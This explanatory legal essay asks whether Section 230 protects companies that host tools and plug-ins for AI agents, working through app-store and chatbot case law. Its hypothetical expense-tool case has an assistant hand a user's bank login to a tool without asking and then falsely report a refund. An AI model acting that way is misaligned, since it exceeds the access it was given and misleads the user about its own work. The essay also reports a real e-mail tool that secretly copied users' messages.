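# Whether Section 230 would protect companies that host tools and plug-ins for AI agents

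## What Section 230 protects, and what a host of AI agent tools does

Section 230 is a 1996 US federal law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material someone else supplied. Because of it, a person defamed in a Facebook post can ordinarily sue its author but not Facebook. Congress wrote the law with bulletin boards and internet access companies in mind, and courts have since applied it to search engines, social networks and online shops.

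An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, often by calling tools (some companies call them plug-ins). A tool is software, written by an outside developer, that fetches data or takes an action such as sending an e-mail or making a payment. A host is a company or project that lists, distributes or runs tools written by others, and its catalogue is a tool directory. When a tool steals money, its developer may be untraceable or penniless, so the injured user will seek compensation from the host. Whether Section 230 would defeat a suit against the host depends on the statute's wording and on exactly what the host did.

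### The ruling Congress wanted to undo

American defamation law has long distinguished publishers from distributors. A newspaper that repeats a libel is liable as if it had written it, while a newsstand is liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel. Valerie Brannon and Eric Holmes (2024), in *Section 230*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, trace how judges applied that distinction online. In 1991 a federal court treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor because it had no real editorial control over the publication at issue.

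Four years later, a New York trial judge treated a competitor, the online service Prodigy, like a newspaper. Someone had posted messages on Prodigy's "Money Talk" bulletin board accusing the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud. Prodigy, which had at least two million subscribers, argued that nobody could read 60,000 messages a day before they went up. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, Justice Stuart Ain (1995) still held that Prodigy was a publisher. It had advertised itself as a family service and likened itself to a newspaper. It also used software to screen posts for offensive language and let "board leaders" delete posts. Ain reasoned that a company that chose editorial control for commercial gain should accept the resulting liability, and he expected the market to compensate it for the extra risk.

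Under *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a service that moderated content faced more liability than one that did nothing. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden proposed the amendment that became Section 230, and the conference report named overruling the decision as one of its specific purposes. A tool host that screens its directory today is in roughly the same position as Prodigy was in 1995.

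### What the statute covers

The central rule of Section 230 is subsection (c)(1) of *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code. It bars courts from treating the provider or user of an interactive computer service as the publisher or speaker of information that another information content provider supplied.

Subsection (f) defines an interactive computer service as any information service, system or "access software provider" that gives multiple users access to a computer server. Courts have read this definition broadly, and Brannon and Holmes list Google, Amazon, Craigslist, broadband companies and web hosts among the services that qualified. The subsection defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A company can be both, in which case it is protected for what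 its users wrote but can be liable for what it wrote itself.

The definition of access software provider has an oddly modern ring. It takes in anyone who provides software or "enabling tools" that do at least one of the following:

- filter, screen, allow or disallow content;
- pick, choose, analyze or digest content;
- transmit, receive, display, forward, cache, search, subset, organize, reorganize or translate content.

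The definition's list of activities includes much of what a tool directory does and some of what an AI assistant does when it selects a tool and condenses the tool's reply, but it does not include "create." The definition determines only who may invoke the law. A company that picks and digests content still has to show that the content in dispute came from someone else.

Subsection (c)(2) adds two narrower protections. Under (c)(2)(A), a service is not liable for acting voluntarily and in good faith to restrict material that it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable". Under (c)(2)(B), it is not liable for giving others the technical means to restrict such material. (Because of a drafting error, (c)(2)(B) refers to the wrong paragraph; courts read it as referring to (c)(2)(A).) A host could try to use (c)(2)(A) as a defense if a developer sued it for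 removing a suspicious tool, but the provision would be little help if a user sued because the host had left the tool up.

Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, intellectual property law, or the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, a 1986 law on the interception of messages, and similar state laws. In 2018 Congress added an exception for certain sex-trafficking cases. Other state law applies only where it is consistent with Section 230, so the defence can defeat the ordinary state-law claims that an injured user would bring, such as negligence. The privacy exception could matter more for agent tools than it did for bulletin boards, since many tools read their users' email.

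### How judges turned the text into a test

The first federal appeals court to interpret (c)(1) read it broadly. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an unknown person used an America Online (AOL) bulletin board to advertise T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack, and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who was not involved. By the end of the month, Zeran was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL said it would take the first post down, but more appeared. Zeran sued, arguing that Congress had used only the word "publisher" and so distributors were still liable for material they had been notified about.

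In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Chief Judge Wilkinson rejected the argument that Section 230 still allows services to be held liable as distributors once they have notice. He treated a distributor as one kind of publisher, because a service that receives a complaint must decide, as publishers do, whether to keep, edit or withdraw the item. He also objected on practical grounds that if notice created liability, every complaint would call for an investigation and a quick legal judgment, and the safe course would be to delete whatever anyone complained about. Services that looked for bad material would only collect more notices against themselves.

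If *Zeran* carries over from messages to software, a host that ignored a specific warning about a dangerous tool would keep its defence. Extending it this way is an inference. Most federal appeals courts adopted *Zeran*'s reasoning, but Brannon and Holmes note that some recent decisions suggest a retreat from it. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told a Senate committee that critics fall into two camps (*Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, 2026). One holds that (c)(2) alone would have solved the *Stratton Oakmont* problem, so (c)(1) was never needed. The other accepts the statute as written and blames *Zeran* for erasing the line between publisher and distributor. Carson did not choose between them.

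The working test comes from a case about fake profiles. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend posted nude photographs of her on Yahoo with her work contact details, and strange men began turning up at her office. A Yahoo director promised to see to the removal; some two months later the profiles were still up, and Barnes sued. Judge O'Scannlain (2009), in *Barnes v. Yahoo, Inc*, held that (c)(1) protects a defendant when three things are true:

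1. The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service.
2. The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of information.
3. Another information content provider supplied that information.

If any one of them fails, so does the defence. A judge asks where the duty that the defendant allegedly broke comes from. If it comes from the defendant's role or conduct as a publisher, the claim fails, whether the plaintiff calls it defamation or negligence. Publishing, for this purpose, means reviewing material, editing it, and deciding whether to put it up or take it down. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc* (2009), the Ninth Circuit rejected Barnes's negligence claim on that ground, because the task Yahoo had allegedly botched was removing content. Her separate claim, that Yahoo had broken a promise, survived. In its amended opinion, the court added that the protection extends to claims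 under federal law as well as state law.

### What the defence is worth in court

If a host loses on Section 230, the claim goes forward, but the user still has to prove it. In a negligence suit, the user must show that the host owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the loss. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court found a platform not liable under an anti-terrorism law without relying on Section 230.

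How early a host can get out of a case matters nearly as much as whether it gets out. Meta faces thousands of suits alleging that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in young people. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some of the claims and let others proceed, and Meta appealed at once instead of waiting for the end of the case. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, dismissed the appeal in August 2026 in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the panel that Section 230 is a defence to liability and gives no right to avoid being sued. She reasoned that Congress grants such a right expressly when it wants to, citing an antitrust provision that spares certain defendants the burden of discovery and trial. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same view in 2016.

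Critics said the decision would hurt small services most. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that the law's real benefit was always early dismissal, and recalls a 2008 opinion in which the same court warned of websites dying by "ten thousand duck-bites". Sophia Cope's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), written for the digital-rights group EFF, argues that a community message board, unlike Meta, cannot afford years of litigation. It predicts that small services will take down lawful material to stay out of court. The privacy group EPIC, which had filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, welcomed the decision in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026).

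The alarm over the ruling is overstated, because a trial judge can still dismiss a case at the start on Section 230 grounds. A defendant who loses that motion can still ask the judge for permission to appeal early, though Meta asked once in this litigation and the judge refused. In the western states, however, a host can no longer appeal as of right before paying for discovery and perhaps a trial. That hurts most where the law is unsettled and a trial judge is inclined to let a claim proceed to see how the facts turn out. Claims over agent tools would fit that description, and a volunteer project that hosts such tools could run out of money before any appeals court heard its best argument.

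### What a tool host does

"Hosting" a tool can mean very different things. In rough order of how deeply the host involves itself, it may:

1. list the tool, so that people and agents can find it;
2. describe it, in the developer's words or its own;
3. rank it, or recommend it over others;
4. vet it, before listing or afterwards;
5. take payment, or a share of the developer's fee;
6. run the code on its own machines, where other hosts leave that to the developer's server;
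7. pass the result to an AI model, which uses it to write an answer or choose the next step.

The early items on the list resemble what Prodigy and AOL did with messages, but in the last ones the host's own systems act on the user's behalf, which neither *Zeran* nor *Barnes* addresses.

The official registry for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools, performs only activities near the top of the list, while OpenAI's app directory for ChatGPT extends to the bottom. The registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, stores a description of each tool and a pointer to its code, but not the code. Under their moderation policy, its maintainers would remove only illegal content, malware, spam and entries that did not work at all, and they told anyone building on the registry to assume little or no moderation. OpenAI opened its directory to outside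 developers in December 2025 and reviewed each submitted app against published rules on safety, privacy and accurate description before listing it. ChatGPT can then call a listed app during a conversation and write up what it returns.

In September 2025 the security firm Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a tool that let AI agents send e-mail, had been secretly copying users' messages to an outside address. Its developer had distributed it through npm, a public registry of software packages. Postmark, the e-mail company whose name the tool used, said it was not involved. Earlier versions had worked as described, so a host that checked the tool only when it was first uploaded would probably have approved it.

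As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a host of agent tools. The closest rulings concern app stores. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a California federal judge found that Section 230 barred claims over scam apps in Google's Play Store, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint. The Ninth Circuit considered an AI agent in August 2026, but under federal hacking law. According to a post under Techdirt's *negligence* tag, the court held that a person, not the software, does the "accessing" that the law forbids.

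### The expense-tool case

There is no decided case to work from, so this section uses a hypothetical one. An AI company runs a directory of tools and states there that it reviews every one. A user asks the company's assistant for help with expenses. The assistant, on its own, picks an expense tool made by an outside developer and gives it the user's bank login. The tool takes $5,000 from the account. The assistant then wrongly tells the user that the money has been refunded. The tool costs $10, and the company keeps 30% of that, or $3.

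The user has at least four complaints against the company. The first, a failure-to-vet claim, is that the company should have checked the tool properly and refused or removed it. The second is that its statement about reviewing every tool was misleading. The third is that its assistant chose the tool and handed over the login. The fourth is that the refund message was false and was written by the assistant, not the developer.

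## Whether listing and vetting a third-party tool counts as publishing

California's federal courts have mostly treated an app store's decisions to check an app, list it and leave it up as publishing decisions, even when the developer built the app to steal from people. A plain tool directory does the same things with tools, so those rulings likely extend to it. The protection weakens when a host makes claims about its own checks, handles the money, or has its own agent choose the tools.

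### A fake wallet in the App Store

Toast Plus was an app in Apple's App Store that passed for a cryptocurrency wallet. Hadona Diep and Ryumei Nagao alleged that it stole about $5,000 from Diep and $500,000 from Nagao, and they sued Apple on ten counts, including negligence, hacking, wiretapping and consumer protection. Their complaint made much of Apple's "rigorous vetting process", which they said suggested that Apple had helped develop the app or at least knew what its makers intended. As Goldman recounts in *Section 230 Protect Apple's App Store from Claims Over Cryptocurrency Theft*, the trial judge replied that reviewing an app and deciding whether to exclude it is publishing, and dismissed the whole case. (Eric Goldman is a law professor at Santa Clara University.)

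In *Diep v. Apple, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld most of that ruling. The App Store was an interactive computer service and Toast Plus was information from another provider, so the only part of the three-part test in dispute was whether the claims treated Apple as a publisher. In the negligence and hacking counts, the plaintiffs blamed Apple for authorizing the app, monitoring it poorly or failing to remove it. The panel called these "quintessential" publication decisions and refused to let the plaintiffs amend those counts.

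The panel was more cautious about two state privacy laws that require companies to keep reasonable security procedures. It rejected the claims under those laws because the plaintiffs had not described an injury independent of Apple's role in monitoring apps, but it left open whether such a duty always amounts to publishing. A host that itself carelessly stored a user's bank login could therefore still face a claim. The decision is non-precedential, so later courts may find it persuasive but need not follow it.

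The panel seems to have been wrong to apply Section 230 to a claim under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, because Section 230 exempts that act by name. Goldman points out in *Ninth Circuit Does More Ninth Circuit Things in its Latest Section 230 Ruling* that the plaintiffs never raised the exemption on appeal. A user whose tool secretly copied private email could raise it, but would still have to show that the host, and not only the developer, had broken the act.

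Other app-store rulings address two more questions. The first is whether software counts as "information" under Section 230. In a case over loot boxes, the randomized prizes that players buy inside video games, the plaintiffs argued that Section 230 covers only speech. According to the law firm Proskauer, the court disagreed and applied it to published content in an app. The second question is whether Section 230 protects hosts that break their own rules. Law Street Media's *Google Prevails with Section 230 Defense in App-Related Hate Speech Suit* describes a case Google won against a complaint that it kept Telegram in its store although the app violated Google's developer guidelines.

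On this reasoning, the failure-to-vet claim in the expense-tool case would probably fail, because another developer wrote the tool and the company's alleged fault was approving it and leaving it up. It would not matter whether the company had reviewed the tool badly or not at all.

A host may lose Section 230 protection if it helps make the harmful software. EZ Lynk offers "tunes" that customize vehicles, and *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) calls it a type of app store. The federal government sued EZ Lynk over tunes that disable emissions controls. The Second Circuit let the suit proceed in August 2025 because the government had alleged that EZ Lynk helped develop those tunes.

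### What the host says about its own checks

Apple called the App Store "a safe and trusted place" and said it held apps to "the highest standards for privacy, security, and content", as Proskauer's *App Store Protected by CDA Immunity and Limitation of Liability for Losses* records. The *Diep* panel held that Section 230 did not cover claims over these statements because Apple wrote them itself. Apple also could not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for its own false or misleading statements.

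However, the plaintiffs had not pleaded the claim properly. Under the stricter rules for fraud-like claims, they needed to say what was misleading, how they had relied on it and why that reliance was reasonable. The panel gave them another chance to plead it.

Goldman objects that plaintiffs can always find a sentence on a website to call untrue. A defendant cannot prove the sentence true on a motion to dismiss, so it loses the early dismissal that Section 230 is supposed to provide. The objection is strong against claims over a word like "safe", which every store uses and which one bad app can seem to falsify. It is much weaker against a statement such as "we review every tool", because the company decides whether to make that statement and whether to carry out the reviews.

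That difference may explain a result that otherwise seems inconsistent with *Diep*. According to Law360, a California judge in September 2026 dismissed the Play Store suit, which accused Google of falsely advertising the store as safe while it carried "pig butchering" apps, which are used in crypto-investment scams. The most likely explanation, though it is a guess, is that the judge thought the complaint was about the apps' presence in the store, as the trial judge in *Diep* had thought of the advertising claims there. But in *Estate of Bride v. Yolo*, a published 2024 decision, the Ninth Circuit allowed misrepresentation claims to proceed over an anonymous messaging app's promise to unmask and ban bullies. If the Google plaintiffs try again, they would have a better case if they relied on a specific statement about how Google reviews apps.

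The company in the expense-tool case made such a statement. If its staff reviewed the tool and missed the fraud, the statement was true and the claim fails. If nobody reviewed it, Section 230 should not help the company. An automated scan falls in between. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes a fraud case over Facebook ads in which Meta defended its failure to spot a suspicious ad by saying that its review was automated. The judge found this "confounding" because Meta had chosen to review ads that way, although the plaintiffs lost on other grounds.

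Proving reliance would be the user's harder problem. Diep and Nagao picked their app from a store, but here the assistant picked the expense tool, so the user may never have opened the directory where the company made its promise. The user would have to show that the promise persuaded them to use the assistant or connect a bank account.

### Where the duty comes from

*Calise v. Meta*, a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision, supplies the method for sorting these claims. Facebook users who had lost money to scam advertisements sued Meta. The court asked two questions about each duty that Meta had supposedly broken:

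1. Does the duty come from Meta's role as a publisher, or from something else, such as a contract?
2. Would the duty oblige Meta to monitor third-party content?

The users' contract claims survived because Meta had allegedly promised to moderate advertisements, and that promise created the duty. Their unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims failed because the duties underlying them arose from running the ads.

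On the second question, a duty triggers Section 230 only if it *necessarily* requires a company to monitor third-party content, even if monitoring would be the most practical way to comply. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), the city barred rental websites from completing bookings for unregistered homes. The websites said this would force them to police their listings. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the websites could check each booking against the city's registry and leave the listings alone.

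Courts have not settled whether one answer against the plaintiff is enough to bar a claim. The Ninth Circuit has suggested that it is, but this is hard to reconcile with its own decisions. It let Cecilia Barnes proceed with her claim that Yahoo broke a promise to remove profiles, although Yahoo would have had to look at the profiles to keep that promise. A host whose contract promises to remove malicious tools should therefore expect to be held to it, even though doing so requires inspecting tools.

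### Taking a cut of the payment

The fullest application of *Calise* to app stores involves slot-machine games in which players buy virtual chips with real money but cannot cash them out. Apple, Google and Meta distributed the games, required developers to use their payment systems and kept 30% of each purchase. In 2022, Judge Edward Davila held that Section 230 barred claims that the companies had promoted the games or helped developers increase revenue, but not claims over processing the payments.

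In September 2025, Davila reached the same conclusion about payments under *Calise* in the Northern District of California case *In re Google Play Store Simulated Casino-Style Games Litigation*. He called payment processing a general business activity, like hiring workers or paying taxes. The same gambling laws would apply to PayPal or Stripe, which are plainly not publishers. On the second question, the companies argued that they would have to inspect each app to know which payments to refuse. Davila answered that they could stop processing payments altogether and let developers use outside processors. That might cost the companies billions in commissions, but it would not require them to inspect any apps.

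The comparison with PayPal is persuasive. The argument about giving up payments is weaker, because a company can escape almost any duty to monitor by abandoning the business that creates the duty. Davila recognized this problem and suggested that the answer might change if giving up payments would stop the companies from publishing apps or threaten their existence. He also acknowledged that no precedent explains how to decide when monitoring is necessary, and he sent the question to the Ninth Circuit himself.

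Before that court, Google (2026) argues that distributing content for pay is itself publishing. It also relies on precedents about "neutral tools", website features that work the same way for lawful and unlawful content. Davila had held that those precedents concern who created the content, a point nobody disputed. Meta (2026) describes the claims as an attack on hosting the games, including the chips sold inside them. The industry group CCIA (2026) adds that helping developers get paid is part of publishing their apps.

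An earlier ruling supports the platforms. Section 230 shielded Google in the loot-box case even though the plaintiffs complained that it profited from in-game purchases, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Google Wins Motion to Dismiss Loot Box Class Action* explains. Goldman told MediaPost, in *Tech Platforms Can't Shake Suit Over Casino Apps*, that Davila's ruling "dances around really complicated questions" about where publishing ends and a publisher's business model begins.

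EPIC's *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae* (2026) defends the ruling by returning to Prodigy's predicament. EPIC argues that Congress wanted to stop courts from punishing services for moderating, and that a claim creates this danger only if the duty comes from publishing *and* requires the service to find and remove unlawful content. In its view, the casino claims meet neither condition. EPIC's test would narrow Section 230, but the statute would still bar a failure-to-vet claim against a tool host, because that claim meets both conditions.

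The companies filed their opening briefs in appeals 25-7916 and 25-7917 in April 2026, and EPIC filed its brief in July. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December.

Even if the plaintiffs win the casino cases, the user of the expense tool would gain little. In those cases, the payment is the transaction that state law allegedly forbids. Here the company processed a $10 purchase, while the $5,000 left the user's bank account by another route. A claim based on the payment might recover the company's $3 commission, or perhaps the full $10. The user would recover far more with such a claim against a host whose own payment system moved the stolen money.

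Davila dismissed most of the casino claims on other grounds, leaving mainly those under consumer-protection laws outside California. Amazon tentatively agreed to settle a similar suit by paying $2.5 million and using its indemnity rights to let players pursue the developers, according to Law360's *Amazon Deal Would Let Casino App Users Pursue Developers*. The developers objected that this would leave them liable for $140 million, according to Law360's *Amazon's Deal To End Gambling Suit Draws App Makers' Ire*. Such an indemnity would be of little use to a company hosting a tool whose developer has disappeared.

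### Selling a product

Amazon has also lost Section 230 arguments over physical goods. In *Oberdorf v. Amazon* (2019), a dog collar bought from an outside seller broke, and the leash recoiled and blinded a woman in one eye. A Third Circuit panel held that Section 230 protected Amazon from claims over missing warnings in the listing, but not from claims over its part in the sale. The full court later vacated that decision, and the case settled. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that exploded. The claim depended on Amazon having stored the battery, charged the buyer and shipped the order. *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021) extended strict liability to a hoverboard that the seller had shipped directly.

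A tool host that sets the price terms, takes the payment and controls contact with the developer resembles Amazon in these cases. But courts disagree about whether software is a product, and product liability generally covers injuries and property damage, not purely financial losses. So the Amazon cases would help a user more if a tool overheated their battery than if it emptied their bank account.

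### Identity checks, warnings and a report button

A user might instead sue over how the host runs its directory. In *Doe v. Facebook, Inc.* (2026), a non-precedential decision issued on November 3, the Ninth Circuit considered similar claims from a sex-trafficking victim who had sued Meta over Instagram. The panel held that Section 230 barred her claims that Meta should have verified users' identities and ages and warned users about trafficking in general. The panel let her claim that Instagram lacked an adequate way to report trafficking proceed, because Meta could improve its reporting system without necessarily monitoring what users posted.

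By analogy, a tool host would probably not be liable for failing to verify its developers or to post a general notice that tools can steal. It might be liable for giving victims no workable way to report a theft. But that claim would help the expense-tool user only if earlier victims would have reported the tool in time to prevent the user's loss.

It is less clear whether Section 230 bars claims that a host failed to warn users about a specific danger. The panel distinguished *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit allowed a failure-to-warn claim against the owner of a modeling website who had learned from an outside source that particular men were using the site to find women to assault. A host would have similar knowledge if a security firm reported that one of its listed tools steals passwords. But the men's scheme operated independently of what the website published,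 whereas the host itself lists the malicious tool, so a judge could treat a duty to warn about the tool as effectively a duty to moderate. A pending suit accuses Apple of failing to warn about fake wallet apps, and Apple has asked the judge to dismiss it, according to Law360's *Apple Wants Fake Crypto Wallet Apps Suit Tossed*.

### When the agent does the choosing

In the app-store cases, a person chose the app, but an agent may choose a tool without showing its user the alternatives or even the tool's name. The closest precedents for that choice concern recommendations, and the appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 covers those.

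In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected a website's recommendations and notifications because they were ways of publishing what other people wrote. The website's algorithms had steered a man to discussion groups about heroin and notified him when someone answered his post. He bought heroin from that user and died because it contained fentanyl. The panel in *Doe v. Facebook* followed *Dyroff* and rejected the argument that the Supreme Court had overruled it in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

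The Third Circuit drew the opposite lesson from *Moody*, which had described a platform's curation of its feed as the platform's own expression. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had put in her feed. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not cover. It noted that the result might have differed if she had found the video by searching. A request for help with expenses is a little like a search, but the expense tool's user asked for a task to be done, not for a list of tools.

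How far the app-store analogy applies depends on whose agent chose the tool. *Diep* fits well when an independent company's agent finds a tool in a registry that only lists tools, because the registry's role ends with the listing. Goldman makes the same point about Apple, whose role was over by the time Toast Plus reached anyone's phone.

The Section 230 defense fits much less well when the directory and the assistant belong to the same company. The assistant handed over the user's bank login on its own, whereas the man in *Dyroff* decided for himself to buy the heroin. That difference weakens the company's argument that, as in *Dyroff*, its assistant merely recommended a tool. A human bookkeeper who gave a client's login to a thief would owe a similar duty of care without publishing anything. The company could also meet that duty without inspecting any tool if it made the assistant ask before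 sharing a password. The user therefore has a good argument on both of *Calise*'s questions that this complaint falls outside Section 230. A complaint that the assistant only ranked a bad tool first would be much weaker in the Ninth Circuit, though not in the Third.

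## Whether the protection survives when an AI system runs the tool and writes the answer

An app store passes on software and text that outsiders wrote, while an AI assistant that calls a tool writes its own message based on the tool's reply. Section 230 probably still covers a reply that the assistant quotes accurately, but probably not a falsehood that the assistant adds. Courts could rule either way on many of the cases between these two.

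Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley argue in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that no single rule fits every AI system. In their view, Section 230 protection depends on how much of the harmful output a system copied from other people and how much it composed. They wrote about chatbots and did not analyze tool directories, so applying their argument to agent tools is an inference.

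### Material contribution

Read literally, the words "in part" in the statute's definition of an information content provider would cover any website that formats a post. Courts therefore ask whether the defendant materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful.

The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com, a site for finding housemates, made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. These questions allegedly broke housing discrimination law. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not cover the questions, because the site itself demanded the answers, but that it did cover an "additional comments" box where users could write whatever they liked.

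In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), a locksmith who had received a bad review argued that Yelp had become an author by turning reviews into a star rating. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the stars only averaged what users had entered. The Sixth Circuit went further in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). A Google search result had joined the end of one court listing, about indecency with a child, to the start of the next, which was Colin O'Kroley's unrelated case. The court still protected Google because every word came from the page it was indexing.

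### Four ways to produce an answer

Henderson and colleagues apply these precedents to four designs. The first is a baseline model, which has been trained on a vast collection of writing to predict text and has not been refined further. They think it is unlikely to qualify for protection in many cases because it composes new sentences. It may be more likely to qualify when it repeats a passage from its training data or copies information the user typed in.

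A system that only quotes its sources has the best chance of keeping Section 230 protection, because it works like Google's search snippets. But quotations can still mislead. Google once answered a search about what to do during a seizure with a website's list of things *not* to do. Henderson and colleagues expect courts to hesitate to grant protection in such a case, since the system's own alteration causes the harm. *O'Kroley* gives the company some help, because Google was protected there even though its splice also created a meaning that the source lacked.

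An assistant that calls tools most resembles the third design Henderson and colleagues discuss, retrieval with paraphrase, in which the system fetches outside material and the model uses it to write an answer. They consider protection uncertain because the model may add claims that none of its sources made. A citation can make matters worse by making an invented claim seem credible. They mention plug-ins once, noting that the system may not link to the source at all. The user of the expense tool would then see only the assistant's sentence, and would need the company's logs to learn what the tool had returned.

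A German case shows how such errors happen. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, linked two Munich publishers to scams by confusing them with other companies. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that a Munich court treated the summaries as Google's own content because they made connections that none of the linked pages contained. Section 230 was not at issue. In the United States, a court has held that the data company LiveRamp was an information content provider for the dossiers in its marketplace. Goldman dislikes the court's reasoning that a company loses protection by "shaping" content. *Kimzey* suggests why, since Yelp's star ratings also shaped users' reviews and Yelp was still protected.

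The last design adds feedback from paid contractors, who write sample answers and rate the model's output. This makes the company look more like a publisher writing for its own site, while ratings volunteered by ordinary users would not. Henderson and colleagues call the analysis of this design "murkier". One assistant can combine all of these methods in a single reply, so a court would have to trace the harmful sentence to the method that produced it.

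### Who wrote the chatbot's answer

Jess Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, argued for broad protection in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She compared ChatGPT to the comments box in *Roommates.com* because it produces nothing until a user types a request. She also argued that its output rearranges other people's writing, much as Google's snippets do. Courts had also protected Google's autocomplete, which predicts the rest of a search.

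In reply to a reader, Miers conceded that the rearranging argument was not her strongest. She preferred the argument that the user who writes the prompt creates the content. She wrote "who knows" about an AI system that acts without any prompt. That doubt matters for agents because the expense-tool user's prompt asked for help with expenses but did not specify the tool or include the claim about a refund.

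Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* contends that the rearranging argument should fail whenever the plaintiff can show that the false statement did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. The article borrows a point from Eugene Volokh, a law professor who studies AI libel: people also build sentences from words they have seen or heard before, and they are liable for what they say.

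At the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI writes poetry and polemics, which goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", the activities listed in the statute. He then asked counsel to assume that this was right, so the remark shows his leaning but doesn't decide the question. Christopher Cox, who wrote the law with Ron Wyden, was firmer. He said that Section 230 would be no defense for content that ChatGPT creates, and Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* reports that Wyden agreed. Judges give little weight to what legislators say decades after a vote, but the statute's wording supports Cox and Wyden.

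Carson applied that wording to how companies build models. He argued that the company picks the training data, tunes the model and sets its operating limits, so the output is not the information of "another". He accepted that Section 230 may still protect a platform that merely hosts what its users made with AI.

Miers has since moved most of the way toward this position. In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), she describes chatbots as "tightly controlled, expressive systems" whose developers are at least partly creators of the output. She would still shield a company from liability if the user had deliberately defeated reasonable safeguards, and she favors a new immunity written for generative AI. Volokh also says in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that Section 230 does not protect what an AI system generates.

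A company might argue that the chatbot itself is the other "information content provider." Volokh objects, as Reason recounts, that a libeled person would then have nobody to sue. The same would be true of a user whose agent picked the wrong tool.

### The first rulings on generated output

No US appeals court appears to have decided the question by early December 2026. The closest ruling is *Bouck v. Meta*, the Facebook advertising case in which the judge criticized Meta's automated review. Investors had clicked on advertisements that falsely showed well-known business figures promoting a penny-stock scheme. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative, which generates new text and images for an advertiser's message.

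In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg rejected Meta's Section 230 defense at that stage of the case. Meta had argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers supplied everything offensive. Seeborg replied that a service may "structure the information provided by users" but may not create the information (quoted in Tushnet, 2026, *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*). Although the scammers had inspired the wording, Meta's system had written some of it.

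The same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit over similar advertisements. According to Goldman, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and Seeborg held that Section 230 protected Meta when it spread content that the scammers alone had written.

*Bouck* is useful evidence but a weak precedent, because Seeborg had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true and left open how much Meta had contributed. In June he dismissed the case under a federal securities law that bars state-law suits about misleading investors. The plaintiffs had overcome Section 230 by claiming that Meta wrote false statements, but that claim also made the suit one that the securities law bars. This should worry other plaintiffs. A second judge dismissed two similar cases on the same ground in July.

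Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still described protection for generative features as a question of first impression in August. Three teenagers sued xAI in California in March over sexual images that its Grok chatbot allegedly made from their photographs, and that case may produce a more direct answer, according to Miller's *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (2026).

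### Hosting a model that someone else built

In footnote 132, Henderson and colleagues conclude that a company that hosts models made by others "likely enjoys Section 230 immunity", while the model's creator may not. Their example is HuggingFace Chat, which at the time offered only third-party models.

The reasoning applies fairly well to tools. HuggingFace Chat listed models and also let people converse with them. If a host keeps its protection when someone else's model composes an answer, it should also keep that protection when someone else's tool returns a result.

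The footnote covers only text, but a tool may also move money or delete files, and Henderson and colleagues cite no decision that applies Section 230 to a hosted model. The footnote also assumes that the host and the creator are different companies. In the expense-tool case, the company hosts an outsider's tool but built the assistant itself. By the footnote's reasoning, the company would be a host for harm caused by the tool and a creator for harm caused by the assistant.

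### Running the code, choosing the tool, restating the result

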